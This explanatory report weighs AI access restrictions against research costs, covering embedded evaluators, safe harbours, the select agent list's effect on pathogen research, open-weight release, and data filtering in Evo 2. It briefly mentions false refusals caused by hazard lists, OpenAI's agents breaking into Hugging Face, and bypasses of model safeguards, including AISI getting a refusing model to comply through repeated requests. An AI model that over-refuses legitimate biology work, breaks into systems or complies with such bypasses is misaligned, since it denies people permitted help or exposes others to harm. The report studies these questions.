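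OpenAI announced this pilot in November along with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary invitation.

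Some redactions have a good safety reason. The Canadian government's guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). An evaluator can usually follow both without weakening the report much, for instance by leaving out a working jailbreak but giving its success rate.

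Protecting trade secrets can damage a report more. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider vital intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a training method makes a model deceptive, the public can't understand the danger without learning something about the method.

Evaluators may also hold back because they want to be invited again. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits behind the Hugging Face investigation, stood by their findings and said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had written and redacted the report partly with the risk in mind that it could deter companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. That pressure comes from the company's power to choose its auditors, and it would exist even if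 nobody had called the model dangerous.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour can reduce uninvited auditors' fear of lawsuits and account penalties. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise those researchers' accounts and to restore any that the company suspends by mistake. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

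OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. Meta and Anthropic protected only research on traditional security flaws, and each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives little reassurance to researchers whose findings will embarrass the company.

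Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works. The exemption would have covered research on bias and other harms in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused it on the advice of the Copyright Office. Even with an exemption, a company could have closed a researcher's account. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not solve them.

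In January 2026, HackerOne, a security company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if anyone else takes action against them over authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

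HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but a customer can use HackerOne's other services without adopting it. The announcement also doesn't mention account bans, which worry many researchers more than lawsuits do.

A company's promise of safe harbour can't protect a tester from criminal prosecution, which is why Britain has created a power to authorise people who test models for abuse imagery. Nor does it give auditors access to information the public doesn't have. A safe harbour would have helped the health chatbot team with terms of service and bot detection, but the team would still have needed version numbers and information about personalisation.

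### What if attackers pose as researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't gain the protection of a legal safe harbour just by claiming to be researchers, because protection depends on what people do. Researchers have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period. Someone who finds a jailbreak and sells it has broken those rules, and the company can still sue. This is a good argument, particularly since a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter a serious criminal anyway.

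The argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbour. To avoid suspending researchers' accounts, a company has to distinguish researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already shared social media data in a similar way, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might choose only a few partners and exclude their critics. As an alternative, they suggest that companies offer an open appeals process after a suspension, ideally with independent review.

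The danger of the output should decide whether a company checks people before giving them access or reviews their accounts afterward. Wrongly restoring the account of someone testing a chatbot for flattery does little harm. But a later review can't take back a working pathogen recipe that an impostor got from a helpful-only model. Hazard is therefore a sound reason to check people before giving them a model without biology safeguards, but it doesn't justify the same checks for a researcher who studies health advice, or a ban for one who finds copied artwork.

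## What did listing pathogens as dangerous do to research on them?

Outsiders rarely learn how much AI research a hazard label has stopped, because companies keep their reasons and records private. Dangerous microbes are a better-documented case. Federal law sets out what a US laboratory must do to keep select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the government's list of severe threats. Scientists publish their research on these organisms, so anyone can count the papers published before and after the rules changed. A paper on anthrax bacteria cost nearly six times as much after 2002 as before, although the rules probably caused only part of the increase.

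### What the rules required

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from an American culture collection. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that the collection shipped the vials and that police later found them unopened in his car. No law prohibited Harris from possessing the bacteria. He eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud for faxing the collection a false letterhead.

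Congress responded in 1996 with a law that created the select agent list. From April 1997, laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A laboratory that had anthrax bacteria but never moved them did not have to report them. This became a problem in 2001, when somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail, causing 22 cases and five deaths. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the bacteria, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

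Two laws then tightened the system. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred certain people from having select agents, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, and most nationals of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers. Laboratories also had to limit access to people with a legitimate need, submit those people's names and fingerprints for a government security check, and accept inspections. The Act also extended the list to diseases of animals and crops.

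A 2005 rule applied the same controls to every agent on the list, however dangerous it was. In 2012 the government singled out 13 "Tier 1" agents, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, for extra measures such as three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. By the end of that year, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval to work with listed agents.

Compliance was expensive and slow. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an estimate that the new rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) put health screening at one or two months and background investigations at 3 to 24 months. The length depended heavily on the employer, and two-year waits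 were partly due to institutions' own policies, since some institutions required a top-secret clearance while others asked only for the security check required under the select agent rules.

### Counting the papers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for the effects of the two laws in the scientific literature. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, collected papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus and, for comparison, on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. They excluded papers that the rules couldn't affect, such as reviews of earlier work, and took funding figures from two databases of federal research grants.

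Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars for all three organisms. The costs and increases in the table follow from those numbers:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
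| *Klebsiella* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, and the select agent rules can't be the reason. If the same general pressures affected all three organisms, the part of the increase that is specific to a listed organism is:

Corrected increase = increase for the listed organism ÷ increase for *Klebsiella*

Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of 3.7 for anthrax (5.67 ÷ 1.53) and 1.5 for Ebola (2.33 ÷ 1.53). If the cost of an anthrax paper had grown only as fast as that of a *Klebsiella* paper, it would have been about $90,000 after 2002 instead of $333,000.

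The corrected figures are rough because they rely on a rounded average. An average of 3 papers per million dollars could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 before rounding, which alone puts the anthrax result between 3.2 and 4.4. Accounts also differ on the comparison organism, *Klebsiella*. Graber reported in the Scientific American podcast *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that its figures stayed the same. If so, no correction is needed, and the full increases of 5.7 and 2.3 times stand.

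### More papers, and more people leaving

Research on the listed organisms still grew. Funding rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and Dias and colleagues found increases in papers per year, researchers and new authors. But each dollar produced fewer papers. For anthrax, the number of papers per $10 million fell from 170 to 30. If it had declined only as much as it did for *Klebsiella*, it would have been about 111.

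Several predicted harms did not happen. Scientists did not leave the field en masse, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). More organisations took part and they collaborated more, although many people had expected the work to become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions that could afford the security. The US Army also became much more willing to work with others.

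The results for international collaboration were mixed. After 2002, American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. They wrote fewer anthrax papers with them, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules mainly restricted access to those bacteria, so they would be expected to reduce research that used them most. Laboratories may have been overcautious about all anthrax research, or the new American money may have gone to American partners.

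Dias and colleagues found that authors left select agent research faster than before, which was not true of *Klebsiella* research. Frustration with the rules may be one reason. Morse suggests another possibility, that some of the newcomers were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. A sudden rise in funding attracts such students with or without new security rules.

### Did the rules cause the extra cost?

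Researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who led the Carnegie Mellon study, that they were spending research funds on cameras, guards and walls (Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). They had to record exact volumes even when moving drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory, and some said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funding for required security upgrades.

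Given these accounts, the rules very likely raised costs, but it isn't clear by how much. Comparing anthrax and Ebola with *Klebsiella* corrects only for pressures that affected research on all three. For example, Morse notes that universities increasingly expected scientists to pay their own salaries from grants. That would have made *Klebsiella* papers more expensive too, so the comparison already accounts for it. It doesn't account for several other changes that were specific to anthrax and Ebola.

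The number of newcomers may explain some of the apparent inefficiency. From 2003 the government funded regional biodefence centres that involved nearly 500 lead investigators at almost 300 institutions, most of them new to biodefence, according to the National Academies. A new laboratory spends money on equipment and training long before it publishes anything, so its early years would look inefficient even without security paperwork.

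The type of research may also have changed. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals. After 2001 the government wanted vaccines and drugs as well as knowledge. Infecting people with Ebola to test a drug is unethical, so developers have to show that it works in animals whose disease closely resembles the human one. According to Shurtleff and colleagues, these studies need more staff and far more documentation than basic research, and compete with it for laboratory space. A monkey trial that costs millions might lead to a licensed vaccine but produce only one paper.

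Safety precautions are another large expense that has little to do with the list. Scientists who studied Ebola wore sealed, air-fed suits because there was no approved vaccine or treatment, and they would have needed the suits even without a bioterrorism law. These costs existed before 2002, so they can explain the increase only if more of the money went to experiments that needed the precautions.

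Anthrax and Ebola were both select agents under the same federal rules, yet the corrected increase was 3.7 times for anthrax and only 1.5 times for Ebola. This difference is a reason for caution. Ebola laboratories may already have had most of the guards and locks that anthrax laboratories now had to buy, in which case the rules were very expensive for anthrax laboratories. Or the anthrax letters may have brought more beginners into anthrax research, in which case the rules may have cost those laboratories fairly little. We can't determine which explanation is right by counting papers.

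Most of these confounders would make the rules look more expensive than they were, so the figure of 3.7 is probably too high. A comparison with Germany might give a better estimate. Germany passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001 and kept relying on ordinary laboratory safety laws, some of which date back to 1900, so German anthrax researchers worked with the same bacteria without the American rules.

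### Work that a count of papers misses

The cost per paper does not count projects that nobody started. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked researchers, public health laboratories and companies what they had given up because of the rules. Some institutions had stopped supporting select agent research because of the expense. Others had cut back on visiting scientists, since each one needed a security check, and so had fewer people to train. Researchers also moved to organisms that needed less paperwork. But the team spoke to a limited number of people and could not say how common these indirect effects were. They also found little or no quantitative data on them.

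Listing pathogens as dangerous hindered research on valley fever, a lung disease caused by a fungus that lives in the soil of the American Southwest. John Galgiani of the University of Arizona wanted to know why the disease had become so common in southern Arizona, and he relied on hospital laboratories to send him samples from patients. The fungus was a select agent, and The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* reports that the new rules made handling and shipping it so burdensome that laboratories destroyed the samples instead. Destroying a sample was the easiest way for them to comply.

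Some critics also think curators destroyed many microbe collections to avoid registering them. Morse, who worked for the CDC, replies that the government tried hard to move unwanted collections elsewhere, and that nobody knows how many had already been lost for lack of money.

### Did the list make anyone safer?

Laboratories have to report any theft, loss or accidental release of a select agent. Between 2004 and 2010 they filed 727 reports, none of them about a theft. Only one of the 88 reported losses proved to be real. It was one of 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the package. Morse presents this record as encouraging, and it is, but laboratories did not have to file such reports in the same way before the rules. There is therefore no comparable earlier record, and thefts may have been just as rare in the 1990s.

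The list works best for a pathogen like smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, so anyone who wants it has to get it from a laboratory. Many other select agents live in soil or wild animals, and a person with some training could collect them without going through a registered laboratory. Physical security also doesn't stop an authorised employee. Investigators concluded that the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters had probably come from a federal laboratory.

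Even so, scientists who work under the rules mostly accept the need for them. In one survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security check on individuals as the most effective part. They object to how much the rules demand and which organisms are covered. *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, argues that the rules can keep a pathogen dangerous by discouraging the research that would produce a vaccine or treatment. It also notes that the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce risk.

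### Taking Brucella off the list

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease that makes cattle miscarry and can spread to people who handle the animals or drink raw milk. It is common among wild bison and elk around Yellowstone National Park, and ranchers there have to test their herds. There is a vaccine for cattle, but Montana has wanted a better one for years, as well as one for wildlife.

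To test a brucellosis vaccine properly, researchers need to mix vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones and see which fall ill. The select agent rules effectively prohibited this. Northern Ag Network's *Regulatory Path Finally Cleared for Brucellosis Research* reports that the rules stopped brucellosis research in Montana and Colorado in 2017, because scientists could do these studies only in a high-containment facility run by the US Department of Agriculture. Such a facility is not very practical for a herd of bison. The Montana Stockgrowers Association said the restrictions had "nearly eliminated" efforts on vaccine research. Montana Audubon, a conservation group whose priorities often differ from ranchers', also wanted the listing lifted so that a wildlife vaccine could help bison.

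The law requires the government to review the list every two years. In 2018 Congress added a criterion to the review of animal and plant diseases, so officials must now consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm the development of solutions for the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list.

The review still took nearly five years from the first notice to the removal. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) first asked for comments on removing three *Brucella* species in March 2020 and formally proposed it in January 2024. It received 44 comments in favour of removing all three, 11 more in favour of removing the main cattle species, and two against removing one or more of them. APHIS explained in its *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*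 (2024) that an attacker would need a high concentration of the bacteria to cause disease, that modern farming limits their spread between herds, and that antibiotics work well in people. The listing had also made couriers so scarce and expensive that laboratories could not easily share samples. The three species came off the list on 16 January 2025, along with a horse virus and a crop disease (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024).

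Removing the label from *Brucella* ended the security rules but kept the safety rules, which depend on how easily the bacteria infect people. Scientists should still handle *Brucella* in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. They need a $150 permit to move it, and vets must still report outbreaks. In Minnesota, hospital laboratories still have to send samples to the state, but they no longer have to rush them there for bioterrorism testing, according to the Minnesota Department of Health.

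APHIS (2024) predicted that the change would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". It is too early to tell whether that was right, because new livestock vaccines take years to develop. When Montana found its second infected herd of the year in late 2025, the cattle had received the existing vaccine, which the state veterinarian described as "not 100 percent effective" in an interview for KTVH's *New details emerge in recent Brucellosis case confirmed in Gallatin County* (2025).

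APHIS also cites valley fever as a precedent. The fungus came off the list in October 2012, and the agency says that more research followed and that doctors now know the disease better. But it gives no figures, and the disease was attracting more attention anyway as the climate changed. In a few years, researchers could get better evidence by counting *Brucella* papers per million dollars before and after 2025 and comparing them with papers on an animal disease that stayed on the list. If the rules caused much of the extra cost that Dias and colleagues found, costs should fall once the rules are gone.

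Removals like this are unusual. The list grew from around 40 agents in the late 1990s to 79 in 2008, and the government has changed Tier 1 only twice since it began, both times to add something. *Trimming tiers* calls this a "regulatory one-way street" and blames it on the lack of published criteria for removal, although it praises the 2024 review for explaining its reasoning more clearly. By contrast, the US Fish and Wildlife Service uses the same criteria to add species to the endangered list and to remove them, so biologists know what they have to achieve.

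### From vials to data

Besides living organisms, the select agent list already covers synthetic DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that this includes only whole genomes, not shorter pieces. Some scientists have proposed a separate grading for pathogen data that could help train dangerous AI models.

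The list has also begun to affect AI research indirectly, since Weidener and colleagues used it to help decide which protein requests counted as dual-use. If AI companies sort requests in a similar way, keeping a pathogen on the list too long could cause false refusals as well as paperwork. Biologists would have trouble getting help even with work that needs no live bacteria and that the select agent rules don't cover.

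The controls themselves are harder to apply to data. Inspectors check a laboratory's records against the vials in its freezers, and a missing vial is a sign that something has gone wrong. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the copy. Delays could also be shorter. Hensley spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from a German institute, whereas an approved researcher could download a dataset in minutes, although security checks and paperwork could still hold up the project. Part of the cost of anthrax research comes from guards, couriers and sealed laboratories, so the 3.7-fold increase is a poor estimate of what similar rules would cost for data.

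## When is a restriction worth the research it costs?

Security rules made anthrax research more expensive, but they weren't necessarily a mistake, because they may also have prevented an attack. A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate work it stops:

Marginal risk × share of misuse stopped > value of legitimate work × share blocked × share of blocked work with no substitute

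Both sides have to cover the same period and use the same unit, such as dollars or lives.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to keep a model's parameters private for six months. It expects $100 million of extra harm if it publishes them, and thinks secrecy would prevent half of that, or $50 million. Legitimate work with the parameters would be worth $400 million. Secrecy would block 40% of that work, and a quarter of the blocked work has no substitute, so the loss is $40 million. The harm prevented exceeds the loss by $10 million, so the company should keep the parameters private, though the margin is small.

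If a rival then publishes an equally capable model, the marginal risk might fall to $10 million, because attackers can use the rival's model. Researchers can use it too, so perhaps only a tenth of the blocked work would still lack a substitute. Secrecy would then prevent $5 million of harm but cost $16 million in lost research, so the company should publish.

### How well does anyone know these numbers?

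In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the danger they pose beyond that from similar models with private parameters, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models people can already download.

Comparing each new model only with those already available can mislead, since many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

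For rare catastrophes, estimates of marginal risk are little better than guesses. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one means an expected loss of $1 billion, while a 1 in 1,000,000 chance means $10 million. Nobody has the evidence to tell such small probabilities apart, yet the choice between them can determine whether a restriction seems worth the lost research.

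How much misuse a restriction stops depends on whether attackers obey it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this point against a proposed US ban on Chinese models, writing that it would achieve little "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. American laboratories would comply, so the ban would block a lot of legitimate work and hardly any misuse.

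The value of research often becomes clear only years later. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025. People clearly reuse open models a great deal, but a download could lead to a new drug or to nothing, and some downloads come from outdated software that keeps fetching old models.

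Refusal tests and the history of select agents show roughly how much work a restriction blocks, but only for particular tasks and organisms. Evidence on substitutes is even more limited and comes mostly from single cases, such as the Nigerian vaccine researcher who switched to DeepSeek.

### What researchers can do only with the parameters

Open-weight models are a good test of this comparison because the same freedom from supervision that helps researchers also helps attackers.

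Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can inspect its internal activity, as Goyal and colleagues did to study lying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that some of the institute's safety research also needs access to model parameters.

Access to a model's parameters also makes results easier to repeat. In its 2024 reply to an NTIA consultation, Hugging Face complained that companies make research less reliable when they hide word probabilities, force users onto new versions, or alter requests and answers without telling users. A downloaded model stays the same, so another laboratory can run the same test on it years later if it also uses the same settings and software.

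People who build safeguards need a model's parameters so they can tamper with a safeguard and see whether it survives. This research can also help attackers. NTIA points out that experiments on open models may reveal weaknesses that closed models share.

A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to a developer. In an emergency, it may also matter that no outside filter can block the work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It turned to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Verified access to a closed model might have worked as well, but Hugging Face would have had to arrange it before the attack.

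Much of this research doesn't need the newest model. Someone developing a way to read a model's internal activity can usually start with last year's model, so keeping the latest parameters private causes less delay than it seems to. It is a bigger obstacle for people studying abilities that only the strongest models have.

An auditor who wants to know where a bias came from needs the training data as well as the parameters, and fewer developers now provide that data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

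### Release can't be undone

A developer that keeps a model's parameters private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Even if every website had removed the file the next day, people who had already downloaded it could have kept sharing it.

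Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the developer thinks a model is probably safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that publishing a model would cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Testing it for three months first would cost $60 million in delayed research. If the tests were certain to reveal the danger, waiting would prevent $100 million of expected harm, which is more than the delay would cost. If they had only a 50% chance of revealing it, waiting would prevent $50 million of expected harm, and the developer should publish now.

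Waiting to publish a model is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. But NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public. Evidence that a model was too dangerous to publish may therefore arrive only after it is released, unless the developer lets outsiders test it first.

Publishing a model also gives up most of the safeguards. The developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy or ban anyone from using it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tests, AISI got it to comply without retraining by repeating the request a few times.

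### The argument in 2023 and 2024

People were arguing for keeping some models closed before the models that now worry people existed. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done much more good than harm until then, but they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

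Seger and colleagues questioned whether the experience of open-source software carries over to AI. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers could probably find its flaws anyway. A patch also normally fixes a flaw completely and spreads through automatic updates. Faults in AI models are harder to trace and fix, and users may avoid an update that removes a capability they want. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative, since the balance between helping defenders and helping attackers depends on the model and on what people use it for.

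They also looked for safer ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, give deeper access to auditors it didn't select, and pay the public for reporting faults. These are sensible ideas, but they can't replace lost research until they are put into practice, and three years later most outside auditors still have only the access of ordinary customers.

Hugging Face, whose business depends on sharing models, defended open release in 2024. It pointed out that keeping parameters private reduces misuse when an attack needs extra training that the developer's online service doesn't offer, when a filter can easily recognise malicious content, and when simple tricks don't defeat the safeguards. If anyone can easily bypass a hosted model's refusals, hiding its parameters achieves much less. Hugging Face also suggested a compromise in which an independent organisation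 approves access for particular research projects.

That objection is weaker now because hosted safeguards have improved. Claude Fable 5's safeguards withstood a public search for a universal jailbreak, although Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower bypass.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restricting them in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It judged that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet.

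This was a reasonable position in 2024, but the evidence has changed. By 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model had reached its own threshold for help with such weapons. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

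The US government has not followed NTIA's advice closely. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that in August 2026 the White House told companies its voluntary pre-release testing would not cover open-weight models. Officials also considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese developers of open models, but backed off after technology companies protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Government evaluators did test GLM-5.2, but only after it was public and could no longer be withdrawn.

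### How much time does holding back buy?

A company that keeps its best model private delays public access to that model's abilities only until someone publishes an equally capable one. Researchers estimate this delay by measuring how long open models take to match the performance of closed ones.

Like AISI and Epoch AI, the software nonprofit Mozilla has made such an estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes it. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a running comparison kept by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

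| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
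| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Mostly 2–6 months |

The true gap may be wider than some of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public test questions, or the private benchmarks may measure harder skills.

The best open models are also too large for most people to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. A university group or a criminal with only one server has to use a weaker model or rent computing power.

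We are only starting to learn how far open models lag behind closed ones in the most worrying abilities. On cybersecurity, the open model GLM-5.3, released in August, matched closed models from about January or February 2026, a lag of roughly six to seven months. It was still behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. With the same lag, an open model would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or November. But AISI warns that earlier lags don't tell us whether open models will reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

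A six-month delay can be valuable in cybersecurity if defenders use it to repair software. But open-source maintainers were already overloaded with reports of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so paying for more maintainers might prevent more harm than extending the delay. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment also suggests delivering each update sooner after publishing the fix, which would not hinder research.

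A delay of a few months helps much less in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If so, delaying public access from January to June would leave the world nearly as unprepared. A restriction on such a model would have to last much longer, and it would block more research the longer it lasted. Amodei wanted both open and closed models tested before release to determine whether the danger is real.

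Many of the most outspoken parties have a financial stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models could benefit from scrutiny of open ones. Nvidia, which led the opposition to restrictions, sells the chips that run open models. The gap estimates from AISI and Epoch AI are therefore more useful than either side's forecasts. They also support one forecast by Amodei, who in May put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October figure for open models is at the low end of that range.

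### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A developer can try to publish a model that lacks a dangerous ability instead of withholding the model entirely. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA rather than text, tried this by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of its training data. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black quote the developers as saying they wanted to share the model openly without spreading the ability to manipulate and design dangerous human viruses.

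The omission covers viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, which are all eukaryotes, as well as dangerous human viruses. It hinders a plant scientist studying a cassava virus and a company that uses a harmless virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. Research on phages is unaffected because they infect bacteria.

Righetti and colleagues measured how well the published Evo 2 model predicts the genomes of human-infecting viruses. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores 4, and Evo 2's median score was about 3.6. All DNA is hard to predict, but a score this close to guessing suggests that the model learned little about these viruses.

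A vaccine group might want such a model to predict which parts of a virus can change without disabling it, so that a vaccine can target the parts that can't. A public health laboratory tracking an outbreak might use it to choose which new mutations to study further. Evo 2 is probably a poor tool for both jobs. There seem to be no figures on how many projects the missing genomes have affected, or on how much better a model trained on them would have done.

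Leaving data out of a model's training doesn't reliably limit its abilities for long, because outsiders can restore some of the missing ability if the model's parameters and the omitted data are both public.

At present, restricting Evo 2 seems unlikely to prevent much misuse or hinder much research. Righetti and colleagues think the risk of misuse is low because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks. Vaccine researchers may be able to use those models too. Whether to restrict a model would matter much more if it were clearly better than every alternative.

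Developers have also had to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk. Pannu thinks that legitimate researchers should have access to dangerous data, but that nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously.

Restricting new data may make more sense than filtering old data out of one model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the protein model AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to build. If data is also the scarce input for dangerous biological models, an attacker could replace a missing model much more easily than a missing dataset. Righetti and colleagues stress that they are unsure of this, and it probably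 varies by biological problem.

### Which facts should change someone's mind?

People who disagree about a restriction often disagree about facts that somebody could check:

| If it turned out that... | The comparison changes because... | This favours |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable open model is already available | Marginal risk falls | Release |
| Novices can carry out a serious attack with the new model but not with any existing tool | Marginal risk rises | Restriction |
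| Attackers routinely defeat the hosted model's safeguards | Secrecy stops less misuse | Release |
| Independent researchers can inspect the model on the developer's servers | More of the blocked work has a substitute | Restriction |
| Defenders are too short of staff to use the extra time | The delay prevents less harm | Release |

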